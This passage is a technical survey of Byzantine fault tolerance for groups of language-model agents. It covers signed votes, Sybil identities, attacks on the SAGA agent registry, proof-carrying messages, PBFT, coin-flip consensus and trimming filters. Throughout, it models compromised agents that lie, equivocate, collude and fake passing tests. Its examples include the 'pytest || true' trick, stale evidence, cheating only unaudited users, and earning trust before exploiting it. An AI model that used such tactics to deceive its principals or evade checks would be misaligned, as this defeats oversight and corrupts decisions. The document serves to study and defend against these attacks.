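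*TrInc* (Levin, Douceur and colleagues, 2009) describes a small device for this, with a signing key and a counter that only goes up. The device signs each message together with a counter value and never uses the same value twice. If the vote on release 12 must carry the number 12, agent 6 can get a signature on "approve" or on "reject", but not on both. If the protocol doesn't tie votes to numbers, receivers must process each sender's messages in order, without skipping any. Otherwise, agent 6 could sign "approve" as number 12 and "reject" as number 13.

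Two quorums of n − f members now need to overlap in only one member, so n − 2f ≥ 1, which gives n ≥ 2f + 1. A group of five agents can tolerate two compromised members with quorums of three, since any two quorums share at least 3 + 3 − 5 = 1 member. Clement and colleagues (2012) showed in *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* that when delays are unpredictable, preventing equivocation is enough only if messages also carry signatures that participants can pass on to others as proof.

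The saving makes the system more dependent on the hardware. Suppose the five agents are meant to tolerate two compromised members, and only agent 5 is compromised, but its owner has broken the counter. The group can still split, with agents 1, 2 and 5 forming a quorum for "approve" and agents 3, 4 and 5 forming one for "reject".

Metere (2026), in *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents*, is more cautious. The runtime controls which jobs agents may run on supercomputers, and it keeps its coordinators' signing keys in hardware so that an intruder can't copy them. It still tolerates only f compromised coordinators out of 3f + 1, because an intruder may get the hardware to sign arbitrary statements. If a coordinator signs two conflicting statements for the same slot, the others can use them as evidence to evict it permanently.

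### Invented members

All these protocols start from a fixed list of members. Douceur (2002) concluded in *The Sybil Attack* that, in practice, a group could not draw up such a list without a central authority. In a Sybil attack, one participant poses as many.

In Douceur's model, participants know each other only through messages. One way to tell them apart is to set each a task that takes up most of an ordinary participant's computing power, storage or bandwidth. An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest acceptable member can still pass as ten members. The tests must also run simultaneously, because otherwise an attacker can take them one after another and create as many identities as it likes.

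Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers does not keep out fake identities. If a newcomer needs q sponsors, q compromised members can admit any number of fake ones. AI agents make this easy, since running another copy of an agent takes only computing time.

Physical robots leave traces that software does not, and these can help reveal spoofed identities. *Guaranteeing Spoof-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks* (Gil, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) uses ordinary Wi-Fi radios to detect invented members of a robot team. A radio signal reaches the receiver both directly and by reflection, and the pattern of directions it arrives from depends on where the transmitter is. By moving, a robot can measure this pattern with a single antenna as if it had several. Identities that come from the same radio show nearly the same pattern, even if they use different names.

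The method turns this similarity into a weight for each identity, so that suspected fakes have little influence on where the robots position themselves. Gil and colleagues proved bounds on the remaining influence, and in experiments with flying and ground robots they detected more than 96 percent of the fakes. The method does not require distributing keys, but its members must be in different places. Seven agents in one data centre, reached over the internet, have no equivalent of these differences in location.

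### Who vouches for an agent

Current agent communication protocols only partly establish identity. Version 1.0 of Agent2Agent lets owners sign the cards that describe their agents, but it does not sign messages. The Agent Network Protocol has the sender sign each request and blocks replays with a time window and a record of one-time numbers already used. Its specification explicitly states that authentication alone does not confer business authority, as Ghosh (2026) notes in *PCM*. A key also shows only that the same holder is speaking again. Defending against invented members requires evidence that two keys have different owners, which the keys do not provide.

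SAGA, a governance system for AI agents, relies on a registry called the Provider, which ties every agent to a human user whose identity an outside service has confirmed. The Provider also enforces each user's rules about which other agents may make contact, and hands out the one-time keys that two agents need to start talking. SAGA assumes that the Provider is honest. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, May 2026) examines what happens if it is not.

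They carried out 16 attacks in six categories. A compromised Provider could lock out legitimate users, admit users without checking that they were real people, and leak private data. It could also ignore an owner's request to shut down an agent, let forbidden agents make contact, or cut off permitted ones. If the Provider skips the check on new users, attackers can again add invented members. Running the Provider on several machines did not help, because SAGA's suggested replication method tolerates crashed machines but not compromised ones.

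Laws and colleagues proposed four designs to replace it.

| Design | How it works | What it relies on | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGA-BFT | Replicas must agree on every operation | At most f of 3f + 1 replicas are compromised | About 1% of SAGA's throughput |
| SAGA-MON | The cloud operator compares requests and replies with the database | The operator's records are genuine | About 95% of SAGA's throughput |
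| SAGA-AUD | Users send test requests whose correct answers they know | The Provider can't recognise a test | About 85% of SAGA's throughput |
| SAGA-HYB | Sensitive agents use SAGA-BFT, the rest mostly SAGA-MON | The assumptions of whichever design an agent uses | From twice SAGA's average latency |

Only SAGA-BFT prevents the attacks. The drop to 1 percent looks too large to be practical, but part of it may come from the software, because SAGA-BFT was tested on a different database product from the others. The drop also matters less for a single conversation than for a busy registry. In tests with agents and servers spread over three continents, making contact took about 2.5 seconds through SAGA-BFT and 0.3 seconds through ordinary SAGA, while the language models' processing took between 8 and 34 seconds per task.

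Monitoring and auditing detect an attack after it has begun. In the experiments, monitoring caught every attack after a brief delay. For auditing, Laws and colleagues derive an expected detection time of δ / (1 − (1 − α)^m), where α is the fraction of requests on which the Provider misbehaves and m is the number of checks an auditor makes every δ seconds. The formula assumes that each check reveals any misbehaviour it meets. With four checks every 15 seconds, the expected detection time is about 20 seconds for a Provider that cheats on 30 percent of requests and about an hour for one that cheats on 0.1 percent.

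The formula assumes that the Provider treats auditors like everyone else, and the experiments attacked all users alike. A Provider that cheats only one user could behave honestly towards every auditor and never be caught, unless that user also runs audits. Monitoring doesn't have this weakness because it covers all traffic.

None of the four designs keeps data private. Agreement among replicas determines what they record but doesn't limit what each can copy, and SAGA-BFT needs more replicas, each of which could copy the data. An attacker can still use stolen login details after the owner has replaced the compromised machine.

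### Proof that something happened

Even a perfect registry can't prevent an agent from signing a false message. Suppose Agent 6 uses its real identity and sends every other agent the same signed message, "the tests passed", when they didn't. It may be lying, acting on a planted instruction, or mistaking a failed test run for a success.

In October 2026, Ghosh proposed a remedy called proof-carrying messages. The agent never holds a signing key. Its tool calls go through a separate service, the attesting signer, which allows or blocks each call and records it in a log that the agent cannot write to. For important calls, another program outside the agent's control runs the tool and reports the result directly to the signer. When the agent makes a claim, it attaches the relevant log records, each with a short mathematical proof that the record belongs to the signed log. The receiver can check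 the records and proofs offline.

Each claim is then marked proven if records from someone other than the agent establish it, unproven if the evidence is missing or is only the agent's own report, and failed if the evidence is invalid or contradicts it. The first version covers four types of claim: that a test command succeeded, that a named person approved a call, that the agent reached a given internet host, and that it wrote a given file.

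Much of the difficulty lies in matching a record to a claim. The command "pytest || true" runs a test suite and reports success even if the tests fail, so a genuine record of its success does not show that the tests passed. The protocol therefore rejects claims about commands of this form. In an early run, a receiver similarly accepted a person's approval of a $5 refund as support for a $50 one, so Ghosh added a check that the approval covers the actual request.

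The evaluation used 926 messages from real test runs, web requests, file writes and human approvals, and 712 of the messages were lies. Receivers accepted ten of the lies (1.4 percent), rejected 626 and marked 76 as unproven. They never treated a claim as proven if it rested only on the agent's own report. Checking a message took about a millisecond, but the sender had to wait about a second for the log to cover its latest records.

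The protocol missed two of the four targets Ghosh had set in advance: accepting no lies and proving at least 99 percent of honest claims. It proved 97.4 percent. In both cases where it failed to prove an honest claim, the agent had reached a web server that returned "not found", and the log recorded this as an error.

Plain Agent2Agent, which checks no claims, accepted all 712 lies, and models of six deployed protocols accepted between 504 and 712. Ghosh built these models from the specifications instead of running the protocols, and some of the protocols were designed for other purposes. For example, payment mandates carry no information about tests, hosts or files, and 450 of the lies were about these. The comparison is therefore less useful for ranking the protocols than for showing that authenticating a sender does not authenticate its claims.

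All ten accepted lies relied on stale evidence. In five, the sender cited a passing test run even though the code had since changed and the test suite had then failed. The records were genuine, but they prove only that an event happened, not that its result still holds. A receiver can refuse old evidence or require a test run that started after the last code change. It can't get proof that nothing else happened, because the sender chooses which records to disclose.

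Proof that tests ran doesn't show that the tests were good either. Some test programs report success when they have been told to run no tests, and they may read their settings from files that the agent can edit. The proof also doesn't show that approving the release was the right decision. A compromised agent can run a thorough test suite, attach valid evidence that it passed, and vote for a version with a back door that the suite was not designed to find.

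The protocol also moves trust to the signer. If all seven agents use the same signer, whoever controls it can fabricate evidence for any claim by any of them, however small f is. Outside witnesses can co-sign the log and so expose a signer that shows different histories to different receivers, but they cannot tell whether a record was true when the signer wrote it.

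## Late messages, leaders and the cost of agreement

Even with a fixed list of members and signed votes, the agents have to decide how long to wait for one another. Suppose the rule requires five votes, and agents 1 to 4 have voted to approve the release. Agents 6 and 7 are compromised and stay silent. Agent 5 is honest, but its language model is still processing a long test log, so the first four agents cannot distinguish it from the two compromised ones.

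If the group expels any agent that misses a deadline, an attacker can get honest agents expelled by slowing them down. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, found this weakness in two earlier systems, Rampart and SecureRing, and noted that slowing a machine is generally easier than taking it over. If the seven agents expel one slow honest member, two of the remaining six are compromised, which is more than a group of six can tolerate.

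### Why no protocol can promise a decision

In an asynchronous network, every message arrives eventually, but there is no limit on how long it takes. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision in such a network if even one participant might crash. The result holds even if no participant lies, no message is lost or damaged, and only one participant has to reach a decision.

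The proof constructs an order of message deliveries that keeps the group undecided forever. As in the argument about the number of rounds, a state is uncommitted if either decision is still possible.

Some starting state must be uncommitted. Otherwise, as in that argument, two starting states with opposite outcomes would differ only in one agent's vote, say D's. If D crashed before sending anything, the others could not tell the two states apart and would have to decide the same way in both.

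An uncommitted group can also always receive any waiting message, perhaps after some others, and remain uncommitted. Suppose this failed for a message to D. Then there would be a moment when delivering the message immediately committed the group to one decision, while delivering it after one more step committed the group to the other. If a different agent takes the extra step, the order can't matter, because neither step affects the other. If D takes it, the others must be able to decide without hearing from D, since D may have crashed. But D may only be slow, and its next steps could still commit the group to the decision that the others did not take.

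Repeating this delivers every message and lets every agent keep working, yet no agent ever decides. The protocol fails even though no agent crashes, because it has to allow for a crash.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that the group will decide, but the orders of message delivery that prevent a decision may be rare. Fischer and colleagues wrote that the problem might still be solvable in practice under more realistic assumptions about timing, or if the group only had to decide with probability 1.

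### Deciding by coin flips

*Another Advantage of Free Choice* (Ben-Or, 1983) presents a probabilistic protocol. With seven agents, at most one of them compromised, each round has two exchanges.

1. Every agent sends its current vote to everyone and waits for six votes. If at least five are the same, it proposes that value. Otherwise it reports that it has no proposal.
2. Every agent waits for six of these reports. If at least five propose the same value, it decides on that value. If two to four do, it adopts the value as its vote for the next round. Otherwise it flips a coin to choose its next vote.

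Two honest agents can't propose different values in the same round, because any two sets of five votes have at least three agents in common. If one agent decides to approve, at least four honest agents proposed approval. Every other honest agent hears from at least three of them and adopts their value, so the whole group approves by the next round.

If nobody decides, the coin flips may still leave all the honest agents with the same value. With six honest agents, the chance of this is at least 1 in 64 per round, even if the attacker controls the order of delivery, so the group eventually decides with probability 1. But this guaranteed chance halves with each extra honest agent, and Ben-Or warned that the expected number of rounds may grow exponentially. Later protocols use cryptography to give all agents the same random coin, and need only a constant number of rounds on average.

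Ben-Or's protocol needs more than 5f participants to tolerate f traitors, so seven agents can withstand only one. Bracha raised the tolerance to just under a third of participants in *Asynchronous byzantine agreement protocols* (1987) by sending messages through a broadcast that prevents equivocation. Decentralized Thoughts' *Living with Asynchrony* (2020) gives the steps of this broadcast. With seven agents and up to two traitors, each agent echoes the first value it receives from the sender. It votes for a value after receiving five echoes or three votes for it, and accepts the value after five votes.

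Five votes include at least three honest ones. The honest votes eventually reach everyone and cause every honest agent to vote the same way, so if one honest agent accepts a value, all of them do. A compromised sender can prevent the honest agents from accepting anything but can't make them accept two different values, so its effect on the group is much like that of a crashed agent. The broadcast needs authenticated links but no signatures.

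### Waiting for the network to settle

Most practical systems rely on timing instead. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer's *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988) defined two kinds of network between the predictable and the asynchronous. In one, message delays have a limit that nobody knows, while in the other the limit is known but holds only after some unknown moment.

A protocol for the second kind of network has to be safe however late messages are. If late messages could cause a wrong decision, the network could still settle down afterwards and meet the assumption, so the protocol would have failed in a network it was designed for. Liveness is required only once delays are bounded, and they need to stay bounded only long enough for the group to finish. Dwork and colleagues proved the one-third limit for these networks, with or without signatures. If participants can fail only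 by crashing, fewer than half may crash.

### One decision by seven agents

Castro and Liskov turned this approach into a working system, usually called PBFT. They designed it for services such as file servers, where several machines must carry out the same requests in the same order. One machine, the leader, numbers each request, and the others check that it has not given two requests the same number.

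Suppose the release is decision 12 and agent 1 is the leader. The leader has collected five signed votes, at least three of them for approval, and attaches all five to a proposal to approve.

| Step | Who sends what | What an agent waits for | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The leader sends "decision 12: approve" to the others | A correctly signed proposal that conflicts with no earlier one | 6 |
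| Prepare | The six others each confirm the proposal to everyone else | The proposal and four matching confirmations, which makes five agents | 36 |
| Commit | All seven tell everyone else that they are prepared | Five matching messages, counting its own | 42 |

Because the prepare step requires a quorum of five, no two honest agents can prepare different values for decision 12 under this leader. Any two quorums share at least one honest agent, and that agent would have had to confirm both values.

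The quorum in the commit step protects the decision if the leader changes. Suppose agents decided as soon as they were prepared, and only agent 2 was prepared when it and agent 1 lost their connections. A new leader could gather reports from agents 3 to 7, find no sign of the approval, and get them to reject the release. With the commit step, agent 2 decides only after hearing from five prepared agents, at least three of them honest. Any five reports leave out only two agents, so they include a report from at least one of those three honest agents.

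The three steps take 84 messages, or 2n(n − 1) for n agents. Collecting the votes adds six. The unsigned algorithm for predictable networks needed 1,092 messages for the same vote. A release manager who asks for the result waits for three matching replies, because at least one of them is certain to come from an honest agent.

### Replacing the leader

If agent 1 is compromised, it may propose nothing or send different proposals to different agents, so each of the others starts a timer when it learns that a decision is due. An agent whose timer runs out stops taking part under the old leader and asks for the next one, attaching proof of anything it has prepared. The new leader needs five of these requests, including its own. It must repeat any proposal that the requests show as prepared, and the other agents check that it does.

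The two compromised agents can't force a change of leader, because at least three agents must ask for it. The agents lead in a fixed order, so at most two compromised leaders can come in a row. Each further failure doubles the group's waiting time, which eventually gives an honest leader long enough to finish, unless network delays keep growing faster than the timer. A badly chosen timer can slow the group but can't make honest agents disagree.

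### When honest agents compute different answers

PBFT is an example of state machine replication. Every honest replica starts in the same state and carries out the same requests in the same order, so they all end up in the same state. This works only if the same request in the same state always produces the same result.

A language model usually breaks the rule that replicas must give the same answer to the same request, because it chooses its words partly at random. If the release manager asks for a summary of the risks, five honest agents may write five different summaries, and the manager never receives three matching replies. If each agent also saves its own summary, their records differ from then on. Castro and Liskov also want replicas to run different implementations, so that one bug doesn't affect them all. File servers written by different teams can still give identical answers,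 but different language models generally won't.

Ordinary software has a milder form of the problem. If each replica of a file server stamps a changed file with the time on its own clock, the copies diverge. In Castro and Liskov's solution, the leader chooses the time and includes it in the request. If the other replicas must contribute to the choice, the leader collects 2f + 1 signed values, and every replica applies a fixed rule to them, such as taking the median.

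The five signed votes attached to agent 1's proposal work in the same way. Each agent runs its model before the agreement starts, and the votes then become data that ordinary code can count. If all honest agents vote to reject, at least three of the five votes are rejections, whichever votes the leader picks. An agent that restarts later reads the recorded votes instead of running its model again. Blockchains impose a similar separation. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a blockchain as a deterministic machine that agents can affect only by submitting transactions.

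*Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (He and Yu, 2026) extends this to agents that work together for a long time. All agents share the same log of evidence, such as measurements and the results of actions, but each keeps its own summaries and plans, with links to the evidence behind them. Before an agent acts, a quorum checks the action against a safety policy. Afterwards, the quorum checks that the agents' beliefs still have roughly the same practical meaning.

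He and Yu have tested a prototype only in simulation. Their guarantees assume that the log and the quorum mechanism are trustworthy, but Raft, the protocol they give as an example for replicating the log, tolerates only crashes. They also list checker errors as a fault, since the checker may approve an unsafe action.

Recording an answer gives every participant the same answer, but that answer may be wrong. Castro and Liskov noted that a compromised leader might send the same false value to all replicas, so each replica needs a fixed rule for rejecting bad values. Such a rule is easy to write for a file's timestamp, which must be later than the previous one, but no comparable rule exists for a summary of the risks in a software release.

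### What a bad leader costs

In Castro and Liskov's tests, four replicas took 3.35 milliseconds to process an empty request, compared with 0.82 for a single unreplicated server. Their file system was only 3 percent slower than the standard one. The leader never failed in these tests, and the software couldn't yet replace one that did.

Language models take thousands of times longer over a task, as the SAGA tests showed. If the leader has to write an answer before it can propose anything, the timer must allow for the slowest honest model. With a timer of one minute, two bad leaders in a row delay an honest leader's turn by at least two minutes. A compromised leader can also wait until just before each deadline, which slows every decision without giving the others a reason to replace it.

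Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, objects to systems that vote on one leader's answer at a time because each failed attempt requires new model calls, first by the new leader and then by the agents that judge its answer. Jo's alternative, DecentLLMs, has no leader and scores all the answers at once. A group can also keep its leader and have all agents run their models before the agreement starts. The next leader can then reuse the signed votes, so replacing a bad leader takes only a short timeout and another exchange of messages.

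### Language models behind a leader

BlockAgents (2024) was an early attempt to apply this kind of agreement to language-model agents. Some of its agents write answers, while others evaluate them and record the results on a blockchain. As Jo describes it, the first evaluator to publish a valid block of assessments becomes the leader and debates the block with the other evaluators over several rounds. The block joins the chain if a majority accepts it; otherwise, the process starts again with a new leader.

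Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models*, report that BlockAgents kept the effect of poisoning attacks on accuracy below 3 percent and the success rate of backdoor attacks below 5 percent. These figures apply only to the particular attacks tested. A majority vote alone does not give PBFT's guarantee, because among seven agents, two majorities of four may share only one agent, and that agent may be compromised.

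Luo and colleagues' own protocol gives more weight to the votes of models with a record of good answers and trustworthy behaviour. The model that receives the user's question acts as leader and sends its answer to the others. Each writes its own answer and votes against the leader's if it considers its own better. If the votes in favour carry more than two thirds of the total weight, the leader runs a second round to confirm the result and adds its answer to a blockchain. All messages go through the leader, so their number grows in proportion to the size of the group, whereas in PBFT it grows with the square of that size. To save more time, only a core group of fast, trusted models votes.

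Fifteen volunteers rated the answers of ten models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, on five kinds of task. They rated the weighted system 20.5 percent higher than a single model picked at random, and 8.8 percent higher than a group of models without the agreement protocol. In another test, four models proposed ways to avoid 20 traffic accidents. The volunteers gave the group's choices an average of 92 out of 100, compared with 86 to 88 for the individual models. Luo and colleagues don't mention any compromised models in the accident test, so the test shows that the models can pick good answers from one another's proposals, but not that they can resist an attack.

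The protocol's simulated delay was 27 to 83 percent lower than that of three other agreement protocols. The formula for this delay is 2nT, where n is the number of models and T is the delay of a single wireless channel. It leaves out the time the models take to write and judge answers. Luo and colleagues want vehicles to use the protocol to agree on evasive action within milliseconds, but a language model would often need seconds just to write its proposal.

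The measure of security has a similar gap. It is the probability that the leader's answer wins more than two thirds of the weight, so a group that approves a malicious leader's answer counts as a success. The formula also treats the votes as independent, which leaves out colluding voters. Even among honest models, the winning answer need not be the best. With seven equally weighted models, the third-best answer can win with the votes of its author and the four models whose answers are worse.

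Luo and colleagues also prove that honest models never accept conflicting results and always eventually reach a decision, if at most f of 3f + 1 models are compromised. But the safety proofs assume every model has the same weight. If two compromised models out of seven have earned 25 and 15 percent of the weight, they hold 40 percent, and the argument no longer works. An attacker could gain that much weight by behaving well until its models are influential. The leader also recalculates the weights, and the proofs don't limit the weights a compromised leader may assign.

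Letting only a core group vote means the system can withstand fewer traitors. Ten voting models could tolerate three, but the simulations used a core of five, which can tolerate only one.

The proof that the models always reach a decision assumes a known limit on message delays and has the leader repeat the vote if votes arrive late. It gives the chance of success after k attempts as 1 − (f/(3f + 1))^k. This formula treats each attempt as having a new, randomly chosen leader, but the same leader repeats the vote. Repeating the vote also doesn't help if the votes arrived on time and were negative. If honest models with a third of the weight prefer their own answers, the proposal fails however many times the leader repeats the vote.

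## Agreeing on numbers by discarding extreme values

When a group chooses a number, small differences between its members' values often do no harm. Suppose the seven agents have approved the release and must now choose the percentage of users who get it on the first day. Each agent configures its own data centre. It hardly matters if one uses 12 percent and another 12.3, but a compromised agent that can push one of them to 50 is a problem.

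In *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1986), Dolev, Lynch and colleagues defined approximate agreement. The designer picks a distance ε, as small as desired. All honest agents must finish with values within ε of one another, and each final value must lie within the range of the honest agents' starting values. If the honest agents all start at 12, for example, they must all finish at 12. Lynch recalls in *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* (2025) that the idea came from the problem of keeping computers' clocks close together.

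### Trimming in a group of seven

Agents 1 to 5 are honest and start with 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 percent. Agent 6 sends everyone 0, and agent 7 sends everyone 50. A plain average would give 15.7 percent, which is above every honest value, and an attacker could push it as high as they liked by sending a larger number.

Each honest agent instead applies a trimming filter.

1. It sorts the seven values, including its own: 0, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 50.
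2. It discards the two lowest and the two highest, because f = 2. This leaves 11, 12 and 13.
3. It takes the lowest remaining value and every second one after it (in general, every f-th), here 11 and 13, and averages them.

All five honest agents get 12. The filter discards two honest values, 10 and 14, along with the lies, because it can't distinguish them. But it always discards lies outside the honest range. At most two values are lies, so any lie below all the honest values is among the two lowest, and any lie above them is among the two highest.

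Now suppose agents 6 and 7 equivocate. Both send 0 to agents 1 and 2, and 50 to the other three.

| Receivers | Values received | After trimming | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 | 0, 0, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 | 10, 11, 12 | 11 |
| Agents 3, 4 and 5 | 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 50, 50 | 12, 13, 14 | 13 |

The honest agents no longer match, but the gap between their highest and lowest values has shrunk from 4 to 2. If the attackers repeat the trick, the gap shrinks to 1 in the next round and to 0.5 in the one after. Dolev and colleagues proved that whenever n ≥ 3f + 1, the gap shrinks each round by a factor of at least ⌊(n − 2f − 1)/f⌋ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding down. With f = 2, this factor is 2 for seven agents and 9 for 21. They also proved that no averaging rule that always stays within the honest range can guarantee a larger factor in a single round.

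Each agent must also know when to stop, so it calculates the number of rounds from the gap between the highest and lowest values it received at the start. With the honest values alone, two rounds would be enough to get within ε = 1, but the lies of 0 and 50 raise the number to six, and a lie of a million would raise it to 20. If the agents replace any proposal outside 0 to 100 with a default, an attacker can't force more than seven rounds.

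Unusually, trimming can withstand an attacker who moves from one agent to another. Dolev and colleagues point out that f limits only how many agents are faulty at any one time, so more than f may misbehave over the whole run.

If messages arrive on time, the agents could agree exactly by broadcasting all seven values with the oral-messages algorithm and applying the same formula to the common list. Approximate agreement is more valuable when delays are unpredictable, because no deterministic protocol can guarantee an exact decision under those conditions. With approximate agreement, a late message can shift the result slightly without forcing a choice between two opposite decisions.

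The simple trimming rule needs more agents in this setting. An agent can wait for only n − f values, and two honest agents may miss different honest values as well as receive different lies. Their lists can therefore differ in 2f places instead of f, and Dolev and colleagues' method requires n ≥ 5f + 1, or eleven agents to tolerate two compromised ones. A more complex protocol by Abraham, Amit and Dolev reduced this to 3f + 1, as Vaidya and Garg (2013) report in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*.

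### Lies inside the honest range

Agents 6 and 7 can do just as well with a modest lie. If they both send 14 to everyone, the sorted list is 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 14, 14. Trimming leaves 12, 13 and 14, and every honest agent moves to 13. If both had sent 50, the effect would have been the same, but 14 raises no suspicion because honest agent 5 also proposed it.

The attackers can put the result anywhere from 11 to 13 by reporting falsely high or low values, but not outside that range. Their influence depends on how far the honest agents disagree. If the honest values were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, the attackers could choose any result from 30 to 70.

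Keeping the result within the range of honest agents' first estimates can also exclude the right answer. Gao (2026), in *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, gave four uncompromised language-model agents a staffing problem in which each knew one private fact about the coming week. For some roles, all four facts pushed demand in the same direction, so the answer that accounted for all of them lay outside the range of the agents' first estimates. When the agents could explain their estimates, 220 of 240 runs ended with an accurate result and close agreement, compared with eight when they exchanged only numbers.

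A filter that held these agents to the range of their first estimates would have blocked the correct answer. They would need to discuss their facts first and then apply the filter to their revised estimates, but the filter wouldn't protect that discussion.

### Agents that hear only their neighbours

In a large group, reading every other agent's messages is a lot of work for each agent. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) note that each link between language-model agents adds to the work of every round, and they adapt trimming to written answers on networks with fewer links.

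The standard rule for such networks comes from *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013). Each agent discards the f highest of its neighbours' values that are above its own, and the f lowest of those below its own. If there are fewer than f values on either side, it discards all the values on that side. It then takes a weighted average of its own value and the remaining ones. The agent doesn't need to know anything about the network beyond its neighbours.

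Whether the rule works depends on which agents are linked. Suppose the company cuts the links between agents 1 and 2 and between agents 3 and 4. Exact agreement among the seven agents is still possible, since each has at least five links. But suppose agents 1 and 3 start at 10 and agents 2, 4 and 5 start at 14, while the compromised agents 6 and 7 send 9 to agents 1 and 3 and send 15 to agents 2, 4 and 5.

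| Agent | Own value | From honest neighbours | From agents 6 and 7 | Discards | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10, 14, 14 | 9, 9 | 9, 9, 14, 14 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 10, 14, 14 | 9, 9 | 9, 9, 14, 14 | 10 |
| 2 | 14 | 10, 14, 14 | 15, 15 | 10, 15, 15 | 14 |
| 4 | 14 | 10, 14, 14 | 15, 15 | 10, 15, 15 | 14 |
| 5 | 14 | 10, 10, 14, 14 | 15, 15 | 10, 10, 15, 15 | 14 |

No agent changes its value, so the next round is identical and the two groups never agree. A cleverer averaging rule would not help, because agent 1 cannot tell which neighbours are lying. If the two sending 9 are lying, the honest values run from 10 to 14 and agent 1 must not go below 10. If the two sending 14 are lying, the honest values are 9 and 10 and it must not go above 10. Only 10 is safe in both cases. *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs* (Vaidya, Tseng and Liang, 2012)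 uses this argument to find the exact condition for any rule that computes an agent's next value only from its current value and those it has just received. Agents that remember and relay messages can reach agreement with fewer links. *Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs with Message Authentication* (Vaidya and Tseng, 2026) establishes what networks with one-way links need when agents sign their messages.

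Restoring the link between agents 3 and 4 ends the deadlock. Agent 3 receives 14 from three neighbours and can discard only two of those values. If it gives equal weight to the remaining 14, agent 1's 10 and its own 10, it moves to 11.3. With seven agents and f = 2, the network can lose any one link, but not two. If the two missing links are between four different agents, the deadlock above can occur. If both are missing from the same agent, it has only four neighbours, fewer than the minimum of 2f + 1 = 5 that Vaidya and colleagues proved it needs.

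LeBlanc and colleagues express the condition through r-robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group has a member with r or more links to agents outside it. In the failing network, no honest agent in either group has more than two such links to other honest agents. Since each agent may discard two values from the other group, it may end up using none of them. Restoring the link gives agent 3 a third such link and makes the honest agents' network 3-robust.

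Connectivity determines whether exact agreement is possible, but it does not determine whether agents converge when they discard extreme values. LeBlanc and colleagues describe eight agents in two groups of four, with each agent linked to everyone in its own group and to two agents in the other. The network's connectivity is five, enough for exact agreement with f = 2. But if one group starts at 10 and the other at 14, every agent discards the two values from the other group, so the groups stay at 10 and 14 even with no attacker present.

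The condition depends on what the compromised agents can do and where they are. If they cannot equivocate because every message is a broadcast, the condition uses a slightly more detailed measure called (r, s)-robustness. A network is (r, s)-robust if, for any two separate groups, either every member of one group has at least r links outside it, or at least s agents in the two groups combined each have at least r links outside their own group. The number s matters because an attacker could take over the few agents that connect the groups and keep their values fixed.

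| Can the compromised agents equivocate? | Where the limit f applies | When the honest agents converge |
|---|---|---|
| No | Whole network | If and only if the network is (f + 1, f + 1)-robust |
| No | Each honest agent's neighbours | Always if it is (2f + 1)-robust; it must be at least (f + 1)-robust |
| Yes | Either | If and only if the honest agents' own network is (f + 1)-robust |

Making the whole network (2f + 1)-robust satisfies the last condition regardless of which agents are honest, which a designer can't know in advance. If the limit is a fraction of each agent's neighbours instead of a fixed number, similar conditions apply, with fractions of links in place of counts.

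Checking whether a large network is r-robust is difficult because the definition covers every pair of groups, and LeBlanc and colleagues had no efficient method for it. Building an r-robust network is easier, because they proved that it stays r-robust when a new agent joins with links to any r existing members. For f = 2, a company could start with nine fully linked agents, which form a 5-robust network, and connect each new agent to five existing ones. A network of fifty agents would then need 241 links, compared with 1,225 if every agent were linked to every other.

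LeBlanc and colleagues compared trimming with ordinary averaging in a simulation of 14 agents, one of them malicious. The malicious agent pulled the averaging agents outside the range of their starting values and kept them from agreeing. The trimming agents stayed within their range and reached agreement. Trimming still worked, but more slowly, when about half of the links were missing in nine out of every ten rounds. However, the malicious agent could steer the trimming agents to any value it chose within the honest agents' starting range by starting at that value and never changing it.

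### Several numbers at once

Trimming each number separately can fail when the numbers depend on each other. Vaidya and Garg illustrate this with four agents, one of them compromised. Suppose each agent proposes how to split traffic among three versions of the software. The honest proposals are (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3), and the compromised agent sends (0, 0, 0). For the first version, the four values are 0, 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, and trimming the lowest and highest leaves 1/6. The other two versions also get 1/6. Each share is within the range of the honest proposals, but the shares add up to only half of the traffic.

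Vaidya and Garg therefore require the result to lie in the convex hull of the honest proposals, which is the set of all their weighted averages. If the entries of each honest proposal add up to 1, so do the entries of every point in the hull. When each proposal is a single number, the hull is the range from the lowest honest proposal to the highest.

This stronger guarantee requires more participants as the number of dimensions d grows. With predictable delays, exact agreement is possible if and only if n ≥ 3f + 1 and n ≥ (d + 1)f + 1. For example, four agents with one traitor can't meet this guarantee in three dimensions. Their proposals might be the four corners of a triangular pyramid. Since any one agent may be lying, the result must lie in the hull of every set of three proposals. These hulls are the pyramid's four faces, and no point lies on all of them.

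When there are enough agents, they first broadcast their proposals so that everyone has the same list. Tverberg's theorem states that any (d + 1)f + 1 points in d dimensions can be divided into f + 1 sets whose convex hulls share a point. The f compromised proposals can belong to at most f of these sets, so at least one set contains only honest proposals, and the shared point lies in its hull. All agents then use the same fixed rule to choose such a point.

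If delays are unpredictable, even approximate agreement needs n ≥ (d + 2)f + 1. In 2013, Mendes and Herlihy published an algorithm that matches this limit, as Milentijević and Schmid (2026) recount in *Fast Multidimensional Approximate Agreement with Optimal Resilience Using Ball Validity*.

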